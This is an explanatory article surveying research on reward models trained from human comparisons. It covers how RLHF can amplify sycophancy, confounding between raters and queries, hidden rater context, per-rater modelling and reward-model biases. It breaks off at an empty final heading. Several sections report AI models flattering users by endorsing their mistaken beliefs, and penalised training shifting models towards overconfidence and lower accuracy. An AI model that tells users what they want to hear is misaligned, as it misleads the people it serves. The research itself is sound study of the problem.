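Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt x and the answer y, so a reward model can learn it from the text. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on human comparisons increases sycophancy.

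Consider a query that contains a mistaken belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Since the ideal final step weights each answer with score r by e^(r/λ), the new rate of agreement is the average of A × e^(r/λ) divided by the average of e^(r/λ), both taken over the old model's answers. Subtracting the old rate gives

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/λ)) / E[e^(r/λ)].

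The covariance condition is that training increases agreement exactly when e^(r/λ) is higher on average among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by M₁/M₀, where M₁ and M₀ are the averages of e^(r/λ) among agreeing and correcting answers, respectively.

Suppose the old model endorses the mistake 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.12 higher than every correcting one. At λ = 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to 0.83, so the new model endorses the mistake 45% of the time. If the old model had endorsed it only once in a thousand answers, the new rate would be about three in a thousand. The same score difference therefore adds few errors when the old model almost always corrects the mistake.

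When λ is large, e^(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ and the condition becomes simpler. Let q be the old rate of agreement and G the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. Then

change in agreement ≈ q(1 − q)G/λ.

So the sign of the mean gap G determines the direction of the change. In the example with λ = 1, the approximate rise is 1.9 points and the exact rise is 2.0.

The gap comes from raters' choices between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the pool, the log-odds of each choice equal the difference between the two answers' scores, and the average log-odds over all these pairs is G. Shapira and colleagues treat a positive average as the relevant form of rater bias. The average can be positive for users on both sides of a debate, because it measures a preference for endorsing whatever the user believes.

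G can be negative even when raters choose agreement in most mixed pairs. Following the construction in the paper's proof, suppose nine-tenths of agreeing answers beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, and the other tenth flatter the user so crudely that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds of winning are 0.405 for the first group and −4.595 for the second, so the weighted average is −0.09 and agreeing answers score lower on average.

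Very gentle training would reduce agreement in this case, but stronger training would increase it, because the crude answers soon become too rare to matter and the plausible ones become more common. The direction changes at a λ of about 10, and at λ = 1, M₁ is 1.35 while M₀ is 1. Shapira and colleagues also construct the reverse case, in which gentle training would increase agreement but strong training reduces it because a few correcting answers have very high scores. The mean gap is easier to measure, but the covariance condition gives the right direction at every λ.

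Both results need more care when no set of scores fits the pool. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses where the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the fitted scores favour correction by 0.07. They also prove a threshold for the average log-odds above which the gap is guaranteed to be positive. If all true and fitted choice probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the fitted ones are off by 0.02 on average, the threshold is 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.22.

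### What experiments found about sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions to which a user had added a belief or a challenge, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

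So these reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style, because instructions to support the user also produce a warmer and more assertive tone. The experiment did not control for tone or length. A few prompts also had no wrong answer, such as one where the user guesses the model's favourite colour.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They had a different language model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, which optimises the answers without further training. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. Some match was likely because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers, but the test shows that the gap carries over to another model's answers. A version of that other model trained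 with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before the training. The experiments began with finished reward models, so they don't show whether the gap came from the raters.

Sycophancy also has sources other than preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only learned to predict text already moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they moved more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. These models mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason. In every comparison the researchers could make, the version with further training gave up correct answers more often than the model it started from.

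This second habit appeared when developers trained the models on example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, another open model. The covariance condition allows a change in either direction. The Tülu 3 result is weak evidence about human raters, though, because GPT-4o helped judge the comparisons.

### Correcting the score for agreement

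Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a mistaken belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given query is

λ log(M₁/M₀), or zero if that is negative.

If every agreeing answer scores 0.12 too high, the penalty is 0.12 at any λ. In the example with crude flattery, it is 0.30 at λ = 1, although the mean gap is negative. The researchers prove that the corrected model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all models that agree no more often than the old one. It keeps any sycophancy the old model had. The correction also requires a reliable way to detect both agreement and mistaken beliefs during training, and the language model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The researchers have not tested the correction experimentally.

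Penalizing one feature can also push training towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model while subtracting points for length. Answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

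Something similar could happen with agreement. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight models to people describing a personal conflict. After controlling for the model and the prompt, they found that answers endorsing the writer were about 125 characters shorter than others. A penalty on endorsement would therefore tend to favour longer answers. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that swaps one bias for another, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Developers therefore also have to examine what the trained model writes.

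### When people judge answers to their own questions

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the query also judges the answers, and that using separate raters would therefore produce less sycophantic models. Nobody has tested this directly.

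Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this problem confounding. In the earlier example of medical experts, the labels favour the technical answer with probability 0.75, whereas the average over all users is 0.40. The reward model therefore scores the technical answer 1.10 higher than the other answer, when the intended score is 0.41 lower. At λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the technical answer by 3^10, or about 59,000, whereas training on the intended preference would have divided them by 58. A layperson who asks such a question will then almost always get the answer that most laypeople like less.

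The labels would show the effect of the text itself if the three assumptions listed earlier held. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call these consistency, unconfoundedness and positivity, in that order. Expert users break unconfoundedness because the people who see specialist answers have different tastes from those who don't. If the developer records who is an expert, the assumptions need to hold only within each group, and the developer can weight the groups correctly: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. This works only if laypeople also judge some of the specialist answers.

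Positivity assumes that every text has some chance of appearing, which is unrealistic for whole texts because almost every one is new. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about features. A limited set of features must capture everything in the text that affects people's scores, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing. The model can then predict a new text's score from texts with the same features. The second assumption often nearly fails. For example, complete answers are rarely short, so the data provide little evidence about how much people would like a short, complete answer.

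One experiment tested the effect of correlated features when the labels contained no human bias. Pairs of responses from the UltraFeedback data set were labelled by a formula that gave a weight of one quarter to the rating for truthfulness and three quarters to the rating for following instructions. Reward models saw the texts and labels but not the ratings. When the two ratings were uncorrelated in training, a model correctly predicted the labels of 69.3% of new pairs like those in training, and 64.5% of pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. With a correlation of 0.9, the first figure was still 67.6% but the second fell to 57.8%. The correlation in the full data set is 0.63. A model can therefore give features the wrong weights even when every label is correct, because few training pairs have the features in conflict.

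### A test with two kinds of rater

To study confounding, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data set mentioned earlier. In one part, raters judged the helpfulness of answers to ordinary requests, and in the other, they judged the harmlessness of answers to prompts meant to elicit harmful content. The kind of query in the original data therefore reveals which quality the rater was judging. An extended version adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as which answer to a harmful request is more helpful.

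The researchers built training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the query matched the rater's objective between 50% and 100% of the time. They gave every model the objective and compared three designs. The basic model took the objective as an extra input. The second had a separate output for each objective. The third added an adversary, a small network trained to predict the objective from the model's internal representation of the text, while the model was trained to make that prediction difficult. The table gives the accuracy on new comparisons where the query and objective did not match.

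| Matching comparisons in training | Basic | Separate outputs | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When query and objective always matched, all three designs did little better than chance, and the adversary did not improve accuracy. When 10% of the training comparisons were mismatched, the adversary raised accuracy to 58.9%. Deliberately mixing in a modest amount of such data therefore improved accuracy more than changing the design alone.

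Each model in the experiment had access to the rater's objective, which ordinary preference data do not include, so the task was easier in that respect than it would be in practice. The labels for mismatched comparisons were also synthetic, so those accuracies measure agreement with a model's judgments, not people's.

On comparisons where query and objective matched, the model with the adversary improved from 66.3% to 68.4% as the share of matches in training rose from 50% to 100%. Held-out labels from the original data contain only such matches, so a developer who tested on them would have chosen the model that did worst on comparisons where query and objective did not match.

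## Can more comparisons recover what the text leaves out?

More labels make the vote share on each kind of pair more precise, but the share is still an average over raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what a reward model learns from such averages. It gives each response y a value u(y, z), where z is the hidden context, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week, the instructions or passing noise in the rater's judgment. The rater picks the response with the higher value, and the pool's vote share is the average of these choices over z.

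In one example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which helps most users slightly but harms the poorer ones a great deal. Collecting more comparisons from the same customers would only confirm this result.

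### How a reward model ranks responses from pooled votes

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues define a response's Borda count as the average probability that a rater from the pool prefers that response to another one. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count if every pair appears equally often and the model can give each response any score.

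The proof uses the condition from Xing's attention example, that each response's fitted and observed totals match at the lowest loss:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(c)) = Σ P(y beats c),

where both sums run over all other responses c. The total on the left is larger for responses with higher scores. The response with the higher score must therefore also have the higher total of votes, and so the higher Borda count.

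A Borda count records how many alternatives a response beats for each rater, but not by how much. Suppose A is worth 10 to 60% of raters and 0 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. B is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the other 10%, all of whom value A at 0. On average, A is worth 6, B 2.8 and C 2. A beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, for a total of 1.2. B gets 40% against A and 90% against C, for a total of 1.3, so the reward model scores B highest. If raters who favour A voted for C over B against their real preference, and they made up more than 10% of the pool, B's total would fall below A's.

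The Borda order matches the order of average values when the hidden context adds an independent disturbance, drawn from the same distribution, to each response's value. This assumption is reasonable for passing noise but poor for the Pell Grant example, where one piece of content varies in value far more than the others.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the result to DPO and shows that the ranking also depends on which responses the developer samples. In one example, half the raters value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. If the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two share the rest equally, the trained model ranks the second response highest. At 4%, it ranks the first response highest, even with unlimited labels.

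To see how often this could happen, they estimated the values that political groups attach to the answer options in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda order in 306 of the questions. In half of those, moving less than 23% of the samples between options was enough.

### Detecting hidden context without recording it

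Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible values instead of one score. The simpler version has two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and fits the labels with

P(y beats y′) = Φ((μ − μ′) / √(s² + s′²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If y has a mean lead of 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, y wins 92% of the time. Raising one of them to 2 lowers this to 69%. The model can therefore learn a large s for a response whose contests are all closer than its mean would suggest. A second version spreads probability over ten fixed values and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

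They summarise the result as r², the variance of the means divided by the sum of that variance and the average s². A low r² means much of the variation in value comes from outside the text. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some labels concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. Because the objective could be inferred from the queries, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective. The first version had an r² of 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The second had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

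Both versions detected the mixture, but their results differ so much on the same data that r² is better for comparing data sets than for estimating the size of b. With anonymous labels, r² also can't separate b from choice noise, since both increase s.

The spread can still be useful. The researchers took 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each with a safe response and a harmful one. They scored each response by its 1% quantile, the value its score would exceed 99% of the time.

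| Reward model | Score used | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Harmful responses often scored well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so their scores varied widely and the low quantile was poor. Using the low quantile with the ten-value model cut failures from 47 to 25. The gain came from caution about disputed responses, since both new models did worse than the standard one when they used the mean. Caution suits this problem, but it would also penalise a response that one group badly needs and another dislikes, such as advice about the Pell Grant.

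### What votes cannot tell about average value

Suppose 60% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone picks the response they value more, A gets 60% of the votes, and a reward model scores it 0.405 higher than B. But the average value is 0.6 for A and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.54 for B.

If the minority valued B at 0.1 instead of 10, every vote would stay the same, but B's average would be 0.58, slightly below A's. No number of votes can distinguish these two populations. Knowing b for every rater (+0.4 in the majority and −0.6 in the minority) would not help, because a choice without noise shows only which response a rater prefers, not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of populations to prove that no method can always rank responses by average value from choices like these.

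Noise in individual choices partly reveals how strongly raters prefer one option. If these raters followed the Bradley–Terry rule, the majority would pick A only 52% of the time and the minority would almost never pick it. A's share of the votes would drop to 31%, so B would win.

But noise doesn't solve the problem in general. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of raters slightly prefer a response, with a lead of 0.5, and 10% find it offensive, with a lead of −10.5. The response gets 56% of the votes even though its average lead is −0.6. A population in which everyone had a lead of 0.24 would give it the same share.

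Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can rank responses by average reward even slightly better than guessing if the number of labels it needs may depend only on the average rewards. This holds when there are at least two responses and two types of rater, the probability of a choice changes continuously with the lead, and the labels are anonymous.

One of their proofs dilutes the population with indifferent raters. If everyone has a lead of 1 for y, y gets 73% of the votes, and the majority of 11 labels favours y 95% of the time. If instead 1% of raters have a lead of 100 and the rest are indifferent, the average lead is still 1, but y's share is only 50.5%, and reaching the same confidence takes about 27,000 labels. With a lead of 1,000 among 0.1% of raters, it takes about 2.7 million. Concentrating the lead in ever fewer raters can make any fixed number of labels look like coin flips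 without changing the average. Every possible ranking can produce such data, so no method can do better than chance on all of them.

The proof relies on extremely strong preferences, so limiting their strength would remove some of the ambiguity. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if no rater's lead exceeds 5 in either direction, any response with more than about 63% of the votes has a positive average lead, but closer votes remain ambiguous.

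Average reward is also a debatable goal. Shirali and colleagues choose it because comparisons determine each rater's rewards only up to an added constant, and only weighted sums of those rewards give a ranking that doesn't depend on the constants. But how much a rater prefers one response to another is measured relative to the noise in their own choices, so someone who answers carefully counts for more than someone who cares just as much but answers erratically. A developer who only wants to know which response most people would pick needs g and can ignore these difficulties.

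### Feedback that is unreliable on some queries

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers a problem that affects only a fraction α of queries, the hard ones. There are two possible worlds, which differ in which response is better on hard queries. Labels on these queries lean one way or the other by ε, and labels on all other queries are coin flips. If γ is the cost of assuming the wrong world, then a learner who sees n queries has an expected loss, in the worse of the two worlds, of at least

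(γ/4) × exp(−nακ), with κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε).

When α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, any learner needs at least 397 queries to reduce the expected loss to a twentieth of γ.

A learner with an indicator that marks the hard queries can request labels only for those queries and follow the majority. It needs log(γ/η) / (2ε²) labels, where η is the acceptable loss. In the example that is about 150 labels, and the learner has to go through about 3,000 queries to find the hard ones. For a learner without the indicator who took the majority of all labels, the average lean would be only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the same formula gives about 60,000 labels. The indicator reduces the number of labels needed, but it doesn't make hard queries more common, and Gaikwad's lower bound also applies to learners who have it.

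Gaikwad's description of the labels doesn't quite match the proof. In the description, labels favour the better response with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. But the better response also changes between the worlds, so raters would choose any given response equally often in both, and no number of labels could tell the worlds apart. The proof works only if the probability of choosing a given response changes between the worlds, so it covers feedback that is weak and rare. If raters consistently favour the wrong response on hard queries, the difficulty is the gap between g and g\*, and an indicator helps only by showing where to collect more trustworthy labels.

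### Linking labels from the same rater

Showing pairs in both positions recovers an order effect, but learning about differences between raters requires knowing which labels came from the same person. Two labels per rater on the same pair give the variance of b, as explained earlier. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct the estimate of the average lead. If m is the average lead and V is its variance across raters, then

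P(y beats y′) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V.

They estimate V by dividing the variance of the raters' choice probabilities by σ′(m)², where σ′ and σ″ are the first and second derivatives of the logistic function. In the running example, the vote share is 0.60 and the variance is 0.04. An ordinary fit gives 0.405, while solving for m gives about 0.49, the true average lead. But the formula assumes modest differences between raters. In the example with the offensive response, the ordinary fit gives 0.24 and the nearest solution is 0.28, which is further from the true average of −0.6.

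The average lead can be recovered exactly if one rater of every type labels each pair. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, when these raters all agree, the odds that they picked y equal e raised to the sum of their leads. In the running example, one rater from each half would both pick y with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and both pick y′ with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The sum of their leads is the natural logarithm of 0.32/0.12, or 0.98, and dividing by the two raters gives an average lead of 0.49.

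This method discards every pair on which the types disagree, 56% of the pairs here. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly must discard these pairs to reach the right answer. A developer can avoid discarding them by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but must then train and store all those models.

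The researchers tested the exact method on HH-RLHF conversations with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium texts. With ordinary training, the reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs and the language model on 67.4%. The exact method raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. To get a usable label for each pair, they drew new choices until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with human raters.

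### Estimating each rater's scale

If raters have stable identifiers, a developer can estimate how each one differs from the rest. The difficulty is that most people provide only a few labels, so a separate fit for each would mostly capture noise. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies a standard remedy called partial pooling to people who rated responses from 0 to 100. The method fits a line for each rater,

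rating = slope × reward model's score + offset + noise,

and then moves the slope and offset towards the population average. A rater's own estimate gets the weight τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of that rater's estimate. Suppose offsets vary between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, and single ratings scatter by 20. After four ratings V is 400/4 = 100, so the method keeps half of the rater's apparent offset. After 16 ratings it keeps 80%.

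Raj tested this on 1,394 people in PRISM. On new ratings, one line for everybody had a typical error of 25.5 points, a separate line for each person had 23.7, and partial pooling had 23.3, 8.6% less than the single line. Partial pooling did worse than the single line with about three ratings from a person and better with about five, whereas separate lines needed 20 to do better. Partial pooling also made predictions worse for 28% of raters, a risk for people whose habits really are unusual.

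Most of the improvement does not affect comparisons. Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, but a rater's offset applies to both responses and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The slope does affect choice probabilities, because it determines how strongly a rater responds to a given difference in score. But a positive slope never changes which response scores higher, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without the method. In the running example, the slope could move a rater's predicted probability from 0.6 toward 0.5 or toward 1, but could not lower it to 0.4.

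Raj also tested whether recording demographic groups would be enough. Of six traits, only gender was reliably related to raters' lines, and it explained less than 2% of the variance in offsets. This suggests that identifiers can be used to detect differences in how people use the scale that demographic records would miss.

Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, put rater differences inside the log-odds. Eight mental health clinicians rated the answer options for 57 ambiguous questions, and the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons. They modelled the log-odds that rater a prefers answer i to answer j as

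γₐ + αₐ(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where αₐ is the rater's slope, γₐ is the offset and s is an answer's score. This looks like the logit-scale bias β, but a constant offset can't represent a taste for certain answers. Swapping i and j must reverse the sign of the log-odds, and with this formula that happens only if γₐ is zero. A nonzero γₐ can therefore only describe a preference for whichever answer comes first in the pair. To represent a taste, the rater's term has to depend on how the two answers differ.

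### Giving each rater their own weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, build such a term. Their reward model computes a list of features φ(x, y) from the text, and rater h has a weight for each:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. If w̄ is the average set of weights, rater h's bias relative to the average rater, on the logit scale, is (w_h − w̄) · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)). This bias changes sign when the responses swap places, and it can reverse a rater's predicted choice. For example, if y is one unit longer than y′ and otherwise equal, length weights of 1.386 and −0.405 reproduce the two halves of the running example.

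During training, the model learns the features and each rater's weights together from comparisons labeled with rater identifiers. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only that user's weights, which is ordinary logistic regression. Nobody has to name the features in advance, but the features have to cover what the new user cares about.

Barreto and colleagues also calculate how well the loss in training reflects the loss on new people. With m raters who give n labels each, the two losses differ, with probability 1 − δ, by at most

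(1/3m) × [G + √(G² + 18Gm(W/n + B))], where G = log(2/δ).

Here the loss runs from 0 to 1, W is the average variance of the loss within a rater, and B is the variance between raters' average losses. More labels per rater shrink W/n but leave B unchanged. In an invented example with W = 0.05, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.043 for 100 raters who give 100 labels each. Unlimited labels from the same raters would lower it only to 0.042, while 10,000 raters who give one label each would lower it to 0.007.

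By this measure, asking each rater for a single label is best. But the bound applies to a model that has already been chosen. Learning individual weights requires several labels per person, because single labels don't show how raters differ. A developer therefore needs many raters who each give more than one label.

The main experiment used about 61,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback and simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable features of the text, such as length and number of adverbs. After seeing ten choices from a new simulated user, the model predicted that user's other choices with about 70% accuracy. Two large language models from 2024, given the same ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance. Adapting the last layer of an ordinary reward model did not help either, which suggests that the features have to come from training that distinguishes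 the raters.

The simulated raters suited the method because their preferences were weighted sums of shared features. In a second experiment, existing reward models stood in for users. Given 50 examples, the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. The researchers had removed pairs on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test concentrated on disputed pairs. Neither experiment measured how well the method predicts individual people's preferences.

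### Why response times reveal strength

A choice shows which response a rater prefers, and the time taken to choose may show how strongly. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a rater accumulates evidence before choosing. The total starts at zero and drifts at a rate equal to the lead Δ, with random movement around that trend. The rater chooses y when the total reaches +½ or y′ when it reaches −½.

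With these boundaries, the probability of choosing y is σ(Δ), just as in the Bradley–Terry model. Let z be +1 for a choice of y and −1 for a choice of y′, and let t be the decision time. The evidence ends at z/2, so its average final position is E[z]/2. Since the random movement averages zero, that position must also equal the drift multiplied by the average time, Δ × E[t]. Therefore

Δ = E[z] / (2E[t]).

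The numerator gives the direction, and a short average time makes the result larger. Times are especially informative when choices are nearly unanimous:

| Lead Δ | Probability of choosing y | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.121 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.062 |

Between leads of 4 and 8, the choices barely change, but the time falls by almost half.

In the example with 4.54 against 0.6, the minority would decide five times as fast as the majority. Pooling everybody's choices and times before dividing gives the wrong average, because slow raters add more to the total time and so get more weight. In this example, pooling puts B ahead by 1.09 instead of 3.94. In the example with the offensive response, it gives a lead of +0.27 although the true average is −0.6. The developer must therefore apply the formula separately to each rater, or to each group of raters who share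 preferences, and then average the leads. A method that used the full distribution of times might need less information about who answered, but Sun and colleagues average over raters of a known type.

Researchers trained models to read a person's earlier choices and predict the next one without retraining. In a simulation, GPT-2, a small language model, predicted 69.4% of the choices of an unfamiliar type of rater from earlier choices alone and 87.5% when it also had response times. For familiar types, adding response times lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 90.5%.

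They also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, and treated a small group of them as new. With 16 earlier choices, adding response times raised accuracy on this group from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four, it raised accuracy only from 58.1% to 60.5%. Besides the choices and response times, the model used ratings that each person had given the foods beforehand.

A logistic regression can estimate a new person's preference weights from enough noisy choices, which is how Barreto and colleagues adapt their model. Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to new people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their theorem covers only one simplified model, which has to convert average choices into those weights with a fixed linear rule.

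Long texts pose a bigger problem, because most of the recorded time may be reading. If reading added 1 unit of time to every comparison, four times the average decision time for evenly matched responses, leads of 1 and 8 would appear as 0.19 and 0.47. The larger lead would then look only about two and a half times the smaller one, instead of eight times. Cautious raters, who wait for more evidence before choosing, would also appear to have weaker preferences. Developers would need to estimate each rater's reading speed and caution, and no study has yet shown that this works for comparisons of AI responses.

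### What a new user gains

Knowing how widely the bias term b varies doesn't reveal its value for a particular person, so the remedies differ in how much they help someone who was not among the raters.

| Extra information | What it determines | b for a new user |
|---|---|---|
| None, with distributional preference learning | Spread of b mixed with choice noise | No |
| Two labels per rater on the same pair | Variance of b and an approximate average lead | No |
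| A label from every type of rater | Average lead | No |
| Indicator of hard queries | Where more labels are useful | No |
| Ratings with rater identities | Each rater's slope and offset | Strength only, after about five ratings |
| Comparisons with rater identities | Each rater's weights on shared features | Lasting tastes, after ten or more choices |
| Response times | Strength of preference | Only with that user's own choices and times, or those of a matching group |

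In the running example, knowing a user's p would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 70%, as calculated earlier. Ten of the user's past choices could provide most of that gain. Suppose the model doesn't know p but has seen the user's choices on ten similar pairs, and predicts y if the user picked the response like y at least six times. It would then be right about 67% of the time.

More comparisons from the same person can recover only the part of b that stays the same. A nurse's earlier choices may show that she usually likes short answers, but not that she is in a hurry today. For that, the model would need information recorded that day, such as a sentence in her query.

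## Is it right to call the residual bias?

In statistics, a bias is an error that doesn't average out to zero. The residual b is defined to average zero for every text, so it isn't a bias in that sense. However, b\*, the gap between raters' choices and the intended preference, may be. Papers on reward models use the word more loosely, both for tastes that raters share and for whatever makes raters differ from each other.

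### Two meanings of the word

Length and flattery are visible in the text, so if raters share a taste for them, that taste is part of g. A bad mood or a private prejudice is not visible in the text and varies between raters or occasions, so its effect is part of b. But a prejudice that every rater shared, such as one against answers that mention a certain ethnic group, would be part of g.

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) made a similar distinction early on. It models the recorded preference as depending on what people actually want from an answer, a nuisance feature z (length) and a term η. The term η combines unobserved rater bias (b), such as prejudice about race or sex, with choice noise.

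The remedy they propose works only for z. They trained two reward models together and combined their outputs. One had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million, learned faster and received inputs with random noise added, so it could learn little except crude patterns such as length. Because the small model accounted for length, the large model's scores came to depend on it less. They discarded the small model and used the large one for the final training step. Neither model had any information about the raters, so the method could not separate out prejudices that differ from one rater to the next.

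*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for five biases visible in the text: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each of 100 queries per bias, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to tone it down, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. Three people compared the two versions. Averaged over the five features, the choices of four reward models differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

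Close votes may explain some of that conflict. If 60% of people would pick one version, a panel of three picks the other 35% of the time, so even a reward model that estimated g exactly would conflict with the panel on 35% of such pairs. But close votes can't raise that model's expected conflict above 50%, and the real reward models exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. They had apparently learned to favor these features, though the people in the study did not. The training data slightly favored jargon, since a response that used it won 54.4% of the time when the other response did not. Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and people's choices on the rewritten pairs averaged −0.12, compared with +0.36 for the reward models' choices. This bias is therefore mostly an error in the reward models' estimate of g, with any remainder in g itself and none in b.

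The tested reward models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, so the models conflicted with the majority on only 12.6% of these pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the models on examples with an unwanted feature added to the worse answer. The average conflict rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user, because the original models had favoured these features no more than people did. Training away a preference that people share is a mistake if the developer wants to match their choices, even if the preference looks undesirable.

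### Biased compared with what?

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly uses human preferences as the reference for LLM judges. Its framework, Bridge, assumes that each response has a score that reflects human preferences, and that the judge's score is a rescaled copy of it plus γ times some feature of the text. A positive γ means that the judge values the feature more than people do. The researchers estimate γ by regressing human ratings on the judge's score and the feature.

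They applied this to six judges, using 2,780 rated responses from one benchmark and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For length, γ was negative for every judge on both data sets, from −0.39 to −0.83 on the first and from −0.54 to −2.05 on the second. This means the judges were biased towards shorter answers relative to people. Earlier work had treated LLM judges as biased towards long answers and corrected their scores for it. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to method, because they compared individual answers and the earlier work compared whole systems.

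The two findings could also both be true. Suppose people give a long answer a bonus of 0.8 in log-odds and a judge gives it 0.5. The judge's bias is then +0.5 relative to a standard that gives extra length no value, but −0.3 relative to people. Bridge accepts any reference the user chooses, including a panel of experts, but it can't show that the reference is right. Its estimates are also associations in existing data, and Maia Polo and colleagues warn that omitting a feature from the model can distort them.

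A human rater's residual depends on the reference in the same way. In the running example, half the raters have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.4, so their residuals are +0.2 and −0.2. If the developer hires more raters of the second kind until they make up three quarters of the pool, g falls to 0.5 and the residuals become +0.3 and −0.1. By this measure, the first kind of rater is now more "biased", even though no rater's preferences have changed.

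### What the residual might be

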